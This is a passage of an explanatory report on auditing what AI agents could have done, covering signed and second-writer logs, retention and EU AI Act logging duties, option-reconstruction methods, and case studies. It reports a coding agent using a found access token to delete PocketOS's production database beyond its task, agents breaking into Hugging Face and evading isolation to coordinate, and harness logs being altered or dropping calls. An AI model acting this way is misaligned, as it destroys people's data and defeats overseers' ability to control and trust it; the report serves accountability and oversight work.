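Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures can't close this gap. Suppose an agent's log lists two actions, both allowed. The agent may have taken only those two actions, or it may also have taken a forbidden one that was not logged. The log is the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. A verdict that the agent complied would be wrong in the second case, and a verdict that it didn't would be wrong in the first. The only safe verdict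 is "undecidable", even if the log is signed, because a signature covers only what was logged.

A single reliable log entry can be enough for an option audit to establish that the agent had an option. For example, an entry that shows the agent moving a folder to the archive proves that it could do so at that time. Showing that the agent never tried is harder, because the reviewer needs a record that would have captured every attempt.

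That takes a second recorder that neither the agent nor the harness controls. Dai and colleagues placed one where a harness can't avoid it, recording the harness's traffic with the model and the programs and files it touches. Software then checked the harness's log against this record, and the record against the log. It reported all 28 of the false aider records. In a later test with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though it correctly reported that SWE-agent had dropped calls from 15 of them.

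The last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so if a harness changes it, the second record shows only whether the program reported success or failure. The second record also depends on the operator's honesty unless someone else holds a copy. For one set of runs, the model's provider held a copy, and all 708 stored calls matched it.

For a shared drive, Google's own audit log could serve as the second writer, because the agent doesn't write it. But it records which account acted, and people may share that account with an agent. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log contains three emails and the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have lost it, or a person may have sent it. Giving each agent its own account would rule out the last possibility.

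### What protection adds in delay

Signing and chaining add little delay. Aegis, the checking layer mentioned earlier with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, signs and hash-chains its records, which puts it at level 3. When Nian and colleagues measured 1,000 consecutive calls, the slowest 5% took at least 14.7 milliseconds and the slowest 1% at least 23.1. These times include extracting the call's contents and checking them against policy, so signing and chaining account for only part of them.

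Results for two other systems are similar. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, of which sealing the record takes 0.8. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* takes about 0.17 milliseconds to check a request with one tool call, most of it spent verifying signatures. All three figures come from the systems' developers, and the last was measured on a laptop that was not under heavy load.

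### When only the text survives

Sometimes no log survives, for example when an agent's output ends up in an email or a ticketing system that keeps only the words. Nian and colleagues describe implicit execution tracing, a method for finding out which of several agents wrote which part of such a text. While each agent writes, software slightly shifts its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can later slide a window along the text, score the words inside it against each key, and look for the points where the best match changes.

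In tests with four to six agents, the method identified the right agent for 82% to 87% of tokens and recovered the order of the agents' passages fairly well. In a harder test with all agent identifiers removed, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. Blind guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, far more often than the other methods were, which suggests that the harder test used a stricter measure. Even so, 22% to 24% is too low to rely on in a dispute.

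Even perfect attribution would restore little of what an option audit needs. If the only surviving record from Monday were the message saying the space was free, the marks could show which agent wrote it, but not what the agent deleted, what permissions it had or whether anyone approved the call. Nian and colleagues say the method can't check policies or repair an altered record. Someone also has to switch it on before the agent writes anything.

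### How long the records last

Storage limits probably destroy more evidence than forgers do. By default, Nous Research's Hermes keeps 20 snapshots per project and skips files over 10 MB. If an agent edits the same folder in 30 turns, the first ten snapshots are deleted. All projects also share a 500 MB store. When it fills up, Hermes deletes old snapshots from each project in turn, leaving at least one per project, so work on one project can cause evidence about another to be deleted. Hermes also deletes the snapshots of any project it hasn't touched for seven days.

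The analyst in the office case learned of the loss a week after the deletion, so a Hermes snapshot might have disappeared just before she needed it. A reviewer should copy the whole store as soon as anyone reports a problem. Switching off the automatic clean-up isn't enough, because Hermes still applies the 20-snapshot limit each time it takes a new snapshot.

Records of the same event expire at different times. If the action log lasts six months and the snapshots last a week, a reviewer in the second month can read that the agent deleted a folder but can't see what was in it.

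### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for systems it classes as high-risk. The office's clean-up agent probably isn't one, but an agent that screens job applicants could be. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

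| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | The deployer must do the same with the logs under its control |

Other laws can change the six-month minimum, and both retention articles mention data protection law in particular. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

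The European Commission's *Article 12* lists minimum log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Logs for these systems must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For all other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. None of the three articles mentions snapshots, refused calls or protection against tampering. A log could therefore meet these duties and still be useless for establishing what else the agent could have done.

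Article 21 of the Act requires providers to give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request, but it gives no such access to someone like the analyst. Article 18 requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority may be able to read how a system was meant to work long after the logs of what it did are gone.

The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear. Under the amending regulation, published by the Council of the EU (2026), systems already in use by those dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public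 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs for the losses an option audit examines. Nobody had opened the office's recordings for fourteen months. If the journal had written a year later, the office could have met the six-month minimum and still had no log of the deletion.

### The case against keeping everything

Privacy is probably the most serious disadvantage of longer retention. Suppose Diaz withdraws from the study and asks the office to erase her interview. The office can easily delete the file from the drive, but her voice is also in a month of backups, and her words may be in an action log that quotes the transcript. Those copies would have helped the analyst, but they make Diaz's request harder to fulfil. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the EU's data protection rules, which require organisations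 to hold no more personal data than they need, but they don't offer a worked-out solution.

Snapshots also copy passwords and keys, so a thief who gets into the store may also get into the systems they protect. Storage costs money, especially for deleted files as large as the recordings. A second writer adds to that cost. The ledger that Dai and colleagues kept took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it was used to check, although they calculate that 1.08 times would be enough.

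Engineers have several ways to keep less, and each one takes something away from the auditor.

| Method | What the office keeps | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The entry, without names, passwords or other sensitive text | The removed text, permanently |
| Hashes in place of contents | A fingerprint of each file | The contents, unless a copy survives elsewhere |
| Later erasure of contents | The fact and outcome of each call | The details of older calls |
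| Tiered retention | Bulky records briefly, small ones for longer | Detail, as time passes |

Redaction can remove the recorded reason for an action. If the agent noted that it was deleting a file because Diaz had withdrawn, and the recorder blanked out that sentence, the reviewer would see an unexplained deletion.

The reviewer can use a hash to confirm that an old copy on somebody's laptop is identical to the deleted file. If no copy turns up, the reviewer can't tell from the hash what the file contained. Hashes are also weak protection for short data, because a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers to see which one matches.

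Deleting log entries to honour an erasure request would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by computing each entry's hash from the decision and a hash of the contents, and storing the contents separately, encrypted. When the retention period ends, the software clears the contents, keeps the entry, and records the clearing as a new entry. The chain still passes its check, so a reviewer can prove that a call took place and whether the system allowed it, but can no longer see the details. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also encrypts contents by default and lets the operator disclose single events, so an auditor could read only the entries about the interview folder, but would depend on the operator to disclose the right ones.

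Tiered retention suits an option audit better than the other methods because some of the most useful records are small. The office could keep full snapshots for a month, tool calls for six months, and the tool list, permissions and a file listing for several years. A listing of 10,000 files takes 2 MB, at 200 bytes per file for the name, size and hash. Two years later, a reviewer could still confirm that the recordings had existed and that the agent had permission to move them. File and folder names would have to be numbers, though, because a folder called "Diaz" is also personal data.

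## Reconstructing the options step by step

Suppose Monday's records have survived and nobody has altered them. The reviewer still has to turn them into a list of what people could have done. It is easy to skip something, so a fixed order helps:

1. Fix the moment of decision. For the office this is 10:42:07, just before the agent emptied the trash. An earlier moment gives a longer list of options, so the findings have to state which moment the reviewer chose.
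2. Restore the state of that moment in isolation, on a machine that can't reach the live drive, the bank or anyone's email.
3. List the tools and permissions in force at that moment. Today's settings may differ.
4. List what the agent had read by then, and leave out anything that entered its context later.
5. List candidate actions.
6. Test each candidate. If it depends on files or data, run it in the restored copy. If it depends on permission, compare it with the rules.
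7. Mark each candidate open, closed or undecidable.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for the moment just after the action, and do this for everyone the action affected.
9. Attribute each loss to the action, to time or to someone else.

Listing the candidate options takes the most imagination. The agent's own attempts and notes are a good place to start, and the tool list comes next. The people affected may think of options that appear in none of these. The analyst, for instance, might know that the office's transcription company keeps copies of the audio. Doing nothing, asking someone, and doing the same thing to less data belong on nearly every list.

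As with re-runs of the agent, one success under Monday's permissions is enough to mark a candidate as open, but a failure rules out only the route the reviewer tried.

Attributing lost options takes care because several people may have closed some that week. Suppose a colleague filled the archive disk on Tuesday. After that, nobody could have moved the recordings to the archive even if the agent had left them alone, so the colleague caused that loss. The analyst could still have listened to them on the shared drive if the agent had not deleted them, so the deletion caused the loss of that option.

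| Question | Record that answers it | Result if the record is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When did the agent act? | Action log, checked against the service's own log | The reviewer can only place the action between two other known times |
| What existed then? | Snapshot, or a database copy plus its journal | Anything that came and went between two surviving copies is unknown |
| Which tools did the agent have? | Saved tool list | The tools it used are certain, and candidates that need others are undecidable |
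| What would the system have let it do? | Dated permissions; refusals in the action log | Each successful call proves one permission, and the rest are undecidable |
| What had people told it to do or not do? | Saved instructions, and approvals linked to calls | The reviewer can't tell a breach from an authorised act |
| What had it read? | Message history or provenance record | An option may still be open, but whether the agent knew of it is undecidable |
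| Would the candidate have worked? | A test in the restored copy | Undecidable, unless an outside service kept its own evidence |
| How long could people undo the action? | The retention rules of that date; staging or outbox times | The reviewer can list the loss but not say when it became final |
| Who else changed the same things? | Journal, row history or the service's log | The reviewer can't separate the agent's effects from other people's |

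### What counts as a real alternative

A candidate action counts as a real alternative only if it was permitted, feasible and knowable at the time. Without these conditions, an imaginative reviewer could always find something the agent didn't do, and every audit would conclude that the agent had other options.

In the office, the agent was not permitted to buy a second disk, because nobody had authorised it to spend money. Compressing the recordings was not feasible if they were already compressed, since compressing them again would have saved almost nothing. If the IT department had opened a new storage account that morning without telling anyone, the agent had no way to know that it could move the recordings there.

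"Permitted" has two parts, and it is worth keeping them apart. One is whether the system would have let the call through, written $S(a)$ for a candidate $a$. The other is whether the agent's instructions allowed it, $I(a)$. Write $F(a)$ for whether the candidate would have worked in the time left, and $K(a)$ for whether the agent could have found out about it. Each has the value 1 if the records establish that the condition held, 0 if they establish that it didn't, and ½ if they leave the matter unsettled. Then

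$$\text{open}(a) = \min\{S(a), F(a)\}, \qquad \text{real}(a) = \min\{\text{open}(a), I(a), K(a)\}.$$

A result of ½ means the option is undecidable. Suppose the log proves that the agent could move folders to the archive, but nobody recorded the free space there. Then $S = 1$ and $F = ½$, so the option is undecidable. If a disk report later shows only 50 GB free, $F$ becomes 0 and the option is closed, whatever else is missing. A reviewer can save a lot of work by looking for the easiest disproof first.

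The first formula omits knowledge and instructions because lacking either doesn't remove an option. They matter when the reviewer then asks whether the agent passed over a better option.

People will probably argue most about what the agent could have known. An agent that can search a documentation site could in principle have learned anything on it, so the reviewer should write down what search the agent would have needed. Running a single query is much easier than reading four hundred pages. Asking the manager almost always passes every test, but an agent that asked before each call would be useless. An audit can establish that the agent could have asked, but whether it should have depends on how much was at stake and how much of that the agent could see.

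### Judging without the outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it happened. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who read that the British had won put it at 57%. In a further experiment, he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, but knowing it still raised their estimates.

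A reviewer who has met the analyst will find it obvious that a last-opened date was a poor reason to delete interviews. But at 10:42 on Monday, the fact that nobody had opened the folder in fourteen months may have looked like decent evidence that nobody wanted it. Fischhoff's result suggests that telling the reviewer to ignore the outcome won't correct this hindsight bias.

Evidence that nobody could have shaped to fit the outcome is better, such as a tool list saved at the start of the session, a reversibility label that developers assigned months before, or a plan the agent rejected in writing before the call. An organisation can also split the work between two people. The first gets the records up to 10:42:07, without being told what followed, and lists the candidate actions and how risky each one looks. The second, who knows the outcome, does the rest of the reconstruction. If the first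 person only ever receives accidents, they will soon guess that something went wrong, so their cases should include clean-ups that caused no trouble.

### One laptop and two suppliers

The office case requires a lot of judgement. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song et al., 2026) works through a smaller case with exact rules. An agent is buying one laptop for a school. It reserves the budget, saves a checkpoint and gets the school's approval, then chooses between suppliers L and R. The school's policy allows one approval and a payment to one supplier, and the laptop can ship only after that payment.

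Write $r$ for reserving the budget, $a$ for the approval, $p_L$ and $p_R$ for the two payments, and $s$ for the shipment. The policy permits the sequences $r\,a\,p_L\,s$ and $r\,a\,p_R\,s$, along with any unfinished part of either that starts at the beginning. Call this set of permitted sequences $\mathcal A$. If $h$ is the sequence of authorisations so far and $W_o(h)$ contains the ways to finish buying from supplier $o$, then the open options are

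$$O(h) = \{\, o : hw \in \mathcal A \text{ for some } w \in W_o(h) \,\}.$$

This adapts the paper's notation to an option audit.

| Authorisations so far | Supplier L | Supplier R |
|---|---|---|
| $r\,a$ | Open: $p_L\,s$ remains | Open: $p_R\,s$ remains |
| $r\,a\,p_R$ | Closed: a second payment would break the policy | Open: $s$ remains |

The loss is $O(r\,a) \setminus O(r\,a\,p_R) = \{L\}$, and it happens when the runtime, the trusted program that checks the agent's calls, authorises the payment. The money may leave minutes later, but Zheng and colleagues treat an authorisation as final. If the finance officer could still cancel a queued payment, L would stay open a little longer, so the auditor has to find out which rule applied.

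Suppose the agent restores the checkpoint it saved before the approval. The restored workspace contains neither the approval nor the payment to R, so the agent still appears able to pay L. An auditor who restored only the workspace would wrongly conclude that this option was open. The log of authorisations has to survive the restore, and the auditor has to read it alongside the workspace.

Nobody should blame the agent for closing L, since the school wanted one laptop and any purchase would have closed one of the suppliers. In another example from the paper, a team can release software normally, by getting approval and then deploying, or in an emergency, by deploying and then filing a report. The policy permits both plans but not a deployment followed by approval, so either first step closes one of the plans. If every available first step removes an option for somebody, the loss alone is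 weak evidence that the agent chose badly.

However, it would be a problem if the agent removed R from the plan before anyone had chosen a supplier. The school would have lost a choice it had asked to keep, and a check for compliance with the purchasing policy alone would miss this because every remaining step would obey the policy. Zheng and colleagues accept such a change only if the purchase from R is already complete or the school has agreed to drop it.

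### Four facts and the links between them

The paper's checker needs four facts from the record to decide correctly whether an agent can safely branch, restore or merge its work. The last column of the table shows how they apply to an audit.

| Fact | In the laptop case | What an auditor needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| The structure of the task and its required results | Either supplier is acceptable, and payment comes before shipment | Deciding which options people wanted to keep |
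| Which calls refer to the same action | An approval call that a restore has copied is still the same approval | Counting one action once |
| Earlier authorisations and the progress of each call | The school approved the purchase, and the runtime authorised payment to R | Finding options that had already closed |
| Which rules govern a call that overlaps a change | A payment request arrives while new rules are taking effect | Choosing the right version of the permissions |

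Zheng and colleagues prove that every exact checker needs all four parts of the record. For each part, they construct two histories that have different correct answers but cannot be told apart without it.

They also prove that a list of every call, action and authorisation is not enough without the links between them. Suppose a policy allows one approval, and a restored call is a request to approve purchase 42.

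| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls, actions and authorisations in the record | The same as in B | The same as in A |
| The earlier approval was for | Purchase 42 | Purchase 43 |
| Effect of the restored call | It reuses the earlier approval | It needs a second approval |
| Correct verdict | Safe | Unsafe |

Without the link from the approval to its purchase, the two records are identical, so any method would give them the same verdict and be wrong about one of them.

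The theorem is about restoring and merging an agent's work, but its reasoning also applies to audits. Suppose the manager approved one deletion on Monday and the agent made two, one of duplicate videos and one of the interview folder. The reviewer may have both calls, both folder names and the approval, and still not be able to tell whether the manager agreed to delete the interviews. Nian and colleagues' proposition, described earlier, concerns a missing field, whereas this log contains every item but doesn't record which call the approval was for. The fix is to give every approval a number and copy that number into the call that uses it, which takes a few bytes.

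Speed isn't much of an obstacle to this kind of checking, which took at most 54 milliseconds on test cases that the checker accepted, with up to 128 possible results. The assumptions are harder to meet, because every tool call has to pass through the trusted runtime, and the possible calls have to be finite and registered in advance. Many agents can open a command line and contact a service directly, as one did at a company called PocketOS.

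### PocketOS: what the two companies agree on

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database, the one its customers relied on, with a hosting company called Railway. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database on April 24, 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

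Two first-hand accounts of the deletion are the best starting point. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after it happened. Abdelwahab wrote Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the data was restored.

The accounts agree on the central facts. The agent was working on a task that didn't require deleting anything. In a file on the user's machine, it found a Railway access token, a code that lets software act on someone's account. It then sent one command, `volumeDelete`, which removed the volume (the virtual disk) that held the production database. At that time, deletions through Railway's programming interface (API) took effect immediately, while deletions through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

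On other points the accounts differ, or leave something open.

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | A routine task in the test environment | Fixing something unrelated to the database | The instructions in the Cursor session |
| Limits on tokens | No limits by operation, environment or resource | Workspace and project tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account | Railway's token settings on April 24 |
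| The volume's own backups | Deleted along with the volume | The deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard | Railway's storage logs |
| Recovery | At first, only a copy three months old | All the data | A comparison with independent booking records |

NDTV's later report, *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026), calls the task "infrastructure optimisation", which Crane's post does not mention. A reviewer should prefer Crane's vaguer wording until the session is available. According to ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, Crane later went through what happened on screen, and that recording would be a sensible next source.

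Reports conflict on how much of the data was recovered. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained after Railway's restoration. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full" and reproduces Crane's April 27 message announcing that Railway had recovered it. The message doesn't mention a gap or rule one out.

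Full recovery seems more likely, since Railway was in a position to know, although it also had a reputation to protect. The three-month gap may be left over from the weekend, when PocketOS was running on the old copy. Somebody at PocketOS could check this in a few minutes by taking a booking from April 23 that has a confirmation email and looking for it in the recovered database.

### The agent's confession

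Crane later asked the agent why it had carried out the deletion. In its reply, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane treats this as the agent's admission "on the record".

The agent's own explanation is poor evidence of its reasons. The model wrote it afterward, in response to a question about the disaster, from a conversation that now included the deletion. A language model can produce a fluent explanation whether or not it matches what led to the call. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

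A reviewer can still use the reply as a list of claims to check. The agent says it didn't read Railway's documentation, and the action log should contain any page it opened before the call. The agent also quotes a rule against destructive Git commands, which the reviewer can look for in the saved instructions. No record can confirm the guess unless the agent wrote something similar before it sent the command, and even then the earlier text would prove only that the assumption was in its context.

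Asking the same question 20 times from the same point in the conversation would be an easy further test. If the explanations varied, the published one would deserve little weight, although explanations that all matched could still be wrong.

### The options just before the call

The moment of decision is just before the agent sent `volumeDelete`. Railway's logs should show the exact time. The table lists the options the agent may have had at that moment and what the published evidence supports about each.

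| Candidate | Verdict | Evidence, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report the problem and wait | Open | The agent could write to its user, as its later reply proves |
| Ask Railway's API which environment the volume belonged to | Open | The token covered the whole account, and the API has a query for this |
| Protect the data with a Railway backup, then delete the volume | Closed | Railway's documentation says that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
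| Delete through the dashboard, which allowed an undo | Undecidable | Whether the agent had a browser and a login |
| Copy the database to another machine first | Undecidable | The agent's access to the database, and the free space elsewhere |
| Fix the problem without deleting anything | Undecidable | The error message and the settings files |

The problem was a mismatch in credentials, the passwords or keys that programs use to identify themselves. The agent could have reported it without special permission or research, and nothing in either account suggests that the task was urgent. This one option is enough to show that the agent didn't have to make the deletion, even if we can't tell whether its other options were open.

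The query was technically possible, but it is less clear whether it was a real alternative. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* includes a request for the details of a volume in a specific environment, and an agent that could write a valid deletion command could probably have written that one. The system would have accepted the query, but the agent would have had to use a token that PocketOS had created only for managing web domains. Without the full text of PocketOS's instructions, we cannot tell whether they allowed the query.

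The deletion shows why the two parts of permission need separate entries. The system allowed it, but according to Crane, nobody had asked for it.

A reviewer might mistake making a backup first for a safe option, since it sounds careful and the API has a command for it, but Railway's *Backups* warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The page is undated, but Crane quotes the same line, so it was public by the day after the deletion. An archived copy could confirm that it was there before. The warning is also much easier to notice after the data has been lost.

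Earlier, Crane could also have kept the token out of a file that the agent could read. It is less clear whether he could have created a safer token. Abdelwahab says a project token could be limited to one environment, but managing the live site's domains may have required access to the production environment anyway. A safer token would have had to allow changes to domains but block the deletion of volumes, and Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for third-party apps. To find out whether a safer token was possible, an auditor would need to create each type of token under the rules in force in April and try the deletion on a dummy volume.

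### What was lost, and for how long

The same exercise for the moments after the call has to cover PocketOS, its customers and Railway.

| Option | Before the call | Just after it | After April 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS: use its current data | Open | Closed | Open, by Railway's account |
| PocketOS: restore the volume's own backups from the dashboard | Open | Closed | Undecidable |
| PocketOS: restore the three-month-old copy | Open | Open | Open |
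| Railway: restore the volume from its off-site disaster backups | Open | Open | Railway used it |
| Rental companies: look up Saturday's customers on Saturday | Open | Closed | Expired |

Railway keeps disaster backups in another location, whether or not a customer has set up its own. Railway could therefore have recovered the data at any time that weekend, but nobody else could. Crane told Railway's chief executive about the deletion within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still hadn't told him whether the data could be recovered.

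He had good reason to think it was gone. Railway's API guide described the deletion as permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, antjanlaban describes deleting the wrong volume with the same command on April 13. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. The thread doesn't show whether Railway could have rescued that volume too. Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but here the misleading information came from the company that held the backups. A reviewer therefore shouldn't treat a provider's documentation as proof that an option was no longer available.

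A less drastic deletion might have been harder to reverse. In another thread on the forum, docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had wiped the contents of a database with a command that left the volume in place. An unnamed person replied that Railway's safeguard had worked for PocketOS because the volume was deleted, and that it didn't cover commands run inside a database. If that is right, an agent that had emptied PocketOS's database but left the volume in place might have caused a permanent loss. Reviewers should check whether the recovery rules cover each candidate action before calling it milder.

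PocketOS lost the use of its current data because of the agent's call. Without the call, the database would almost certainly have been running on Saturday, so the comparison with doing nothing is unusually safe. The volume's own backups were lost because of both the call and Railway's decision to let one deletion remove a volume and its backups. Railway's API, which the agent used, had never offered a 48-hour undo, so the call did not take one away.

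The rental companies' loss was the only one that recovering the data could not repair. On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars, and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The agent's call had removed the option of looking those customers up. Railway did not find its own backup until after the weekend had begun, and the data returned after Saturday was over.

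## What cannot be audited afterwards

Three of the six candidate actions in the PocketOS case were undecidable because nobody has published the records that would probably settle them. Other questions would stay open no matter how much anyone had recorded, so a reviewer should work out why a question has no answer before asking for more logs.

Some questions about an agent's options cannot be answered afterwards because a person or program could have saved the relevant fact and didn't. In other cases, the record survives but nobody can restore the state it describes, or the question concerns an event that never took place. The table gives an example of each from a single incident, drawn from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform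 for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

| Gap | Example | Would better engineering close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody saved the fact | The transcripts gave no time for each action | Yes, but only for later incidents |
| Nobody can restore the recorded state | OpenAI had shut down the model behind about 95% of the agents | Sometimes |
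| The event never took place | Many agents stopped before anyone could see whether they would have succeeded | No |

Without timestamps, which take up a few bytes each, the researchers had to estimate when each action happened. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. As Nian and colleagues point out, a reviewer can't recreate evidence that nobody captured. Engineers can start recording any particular missing fact, but they have to guess which facts a reviewer will want, and the tool list is easier to guess than the free space on an archive disk at 10:42.

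OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so the researchers had its transcripts but couldn't question it or run it again. A sealed copy kept for investigators would have made both possible. But it could not have restored a lost state outside any computer, such as what a person knew before reading an email.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process killed them and doesn't know whether they would have achieved their goals. A reviewer can re-run agents to estimate what they would have done, and historical what-if queries can calculate the mechanical consequences of a change to a database, but neither produces a record of what would have happened.

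### Disclosure

Suppose the office's agent mistakenly emails the list of interviewees to a printing company at 10:15. Diaz, who is on the list, had agreed to take part only if nobody outside the office would know. The mail server's log shows that the email arrived, and perhaps that someone opened it at 10:21. Restoring the mailbox doesn't change what that person has read.

From 10:15, Diaz's privacy depends on what the printing company does. The office has lost the option of keeping her participation private, even if nobody at the company ever reads the email.

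The reviewer will find it much harder to establish how far the information has spread. The log shows that at least one person probably saw the list, but not whether that person noticed Diaz's name or still remembers it. The reviewer can't set an upper limit, because the recipient can tell somebody or forward a copy from a system that the office can't inspect. A written promise from the company to delete the message is worth having, but deletion won't make its staff forget anything they read.

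A leaked password is easier to deal with than the leaked fact that Diaz took part, which she cannot change. The office can replace the password, and the old one is then useless to anyone who remembers it. The reviewer only has to find out who used the old password between the leak and the change, which the service's access log may show.

A secret that only the agent has read is also easier to trace, because the agent's copies are in places that someone can list, such as the conversation, saved notes, snapshots and the provider's logs. An engineer can delete those copies, although this gets much harder if the provider has since trained a model on the conversation.

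Some calls disclose information as a side effect, as when moving a meeting in a shared calendar sends an email to everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a call by whether someone can reverse the calendar change, and they leave out the notification. They accept that another reviewer might count it and choose a higher class. An option audit should list the notification separately, because a guest may have learned from it who else was coming.

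Nobody can close this gap afterwards, so useful controls act before the message is sent. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that tracks whether an agent has read any data. Once it has, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. They applied the guard to recorded test runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. It would have requested approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have done so before 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of disclosure.

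### Options that expire or depend on other people

Another person can withdraw a price quote, fill an open appointment or change their mind about a favour, and the agent's log records only the office's side of the exchange.

Suppose the manager gets a $180 quote for a backup disk on Monday. On Tuesday, she tells the agent to clear out old enquiries, and it declines the quote. Four hours later she decides to buy the disk, but the supplier now wants $230. The reviewer has to find out whether the agent cost the office $50.

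| Time | Saved record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:12 | The quote: $180 until Wednesday 17:00, while stock lasts; declining ends it | The price would not have expired by Tuesday afternoon |
| Tuesday 10:50 | A copy of the supplier's web page, with three disks in stock | The office could almost certainly have bought one then |
| Tuesday 11:00 | The agent's message declining the quote | The office gave up the price |
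| Tuesday 15:00 | The manager's order | When the office wanted to buy |
| Tuesday 15:20 | The supplier's reply: sold out, and the next delivery costs $230 | The last disk sold between 10:50 and 15:20 |

The reviewer needs the saved terms to know whether the quote would have lasted until Tuesday afternoon. With them, the main unknown is when the last disk sold. If it sold before 15:00, the office would have lost the low price anyway. If it sold in the 20 minutes after that, the agent's message cost the office $50.

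Nothing in the records supports assuming that the last sale was equally likely at every minute of the 270 between the two stock reports, so the reviewer has no basis for dividing those 20 minutes by 270 and reporting a 7% chance that the agent caused the loss. The supplier's sales log would be much better evidence. Even if it showed that the last disk sold at 13:40, some doubt would remain, because a salesperson with a live quote for a regular customer might have kept one disk back, and may not know whether they would have. The reviewer can report that the agent's message cost the office $50 at most and probably nothing.

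An appointment the office already held is easier to audit. If the agent released it at 10:00 and the booking system gave it to someone else at 10:04, the system's log shows when the office lost it.

It is hard to establish afterwards whether a colleague would have agreed to a request that the agent never made, because there was no decision to record. For example, an agent might delete recordings without first asking the owner of an archive disk for more space. If a reviewer asks her a week later whether she would have agreed, she will know that the recordings are gone and may find it awkward to say no. Her replies to similar requests before the deletion are better evidence, but even if she agreed to four out of five, she might still have refused this one.

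The office could have asked her in advance for a standing permission, say for up to 300 GB for a month. That would have turned her willingness into a permission that a log can record. This only works for requests that someone can predict.

### Options nobody listed

A reviewer tests candidate actions from a list somebody wrote, which may be missing the best one. A program can check every possibility in the laptop purchase because the set of registered calls is fixed, but an ordinary agent has far too many possibilities to check. An agent with only 20 tools and ten sensible ways to call each has 200 possible calls and 320 billion possible sequences of five calls.

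A fast computer might work through all those sequences, but not everything an agent might type into a command line or an email. The agent can write a program that nobody has written before, and the result of an email depends on the reply. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. A list of the agents' options based on the intended uses of their tools would have omitted asking another agent for help.

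"No alternative found" is therefore a weaker finding than "no alternative existed", and a simple calculation shows how much weaker. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that a milder action existed, and $d$ the probability that the reviewer would find one if it did. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a milder action existed falls to

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose the probability $p$ that the agent had a milder action available is 0.5 before the review. If a reviewer who detects 60% of such actions finds none, there is a 29% chance that the reviewer missed one. With a 90% detection rate, the chance is 9%.

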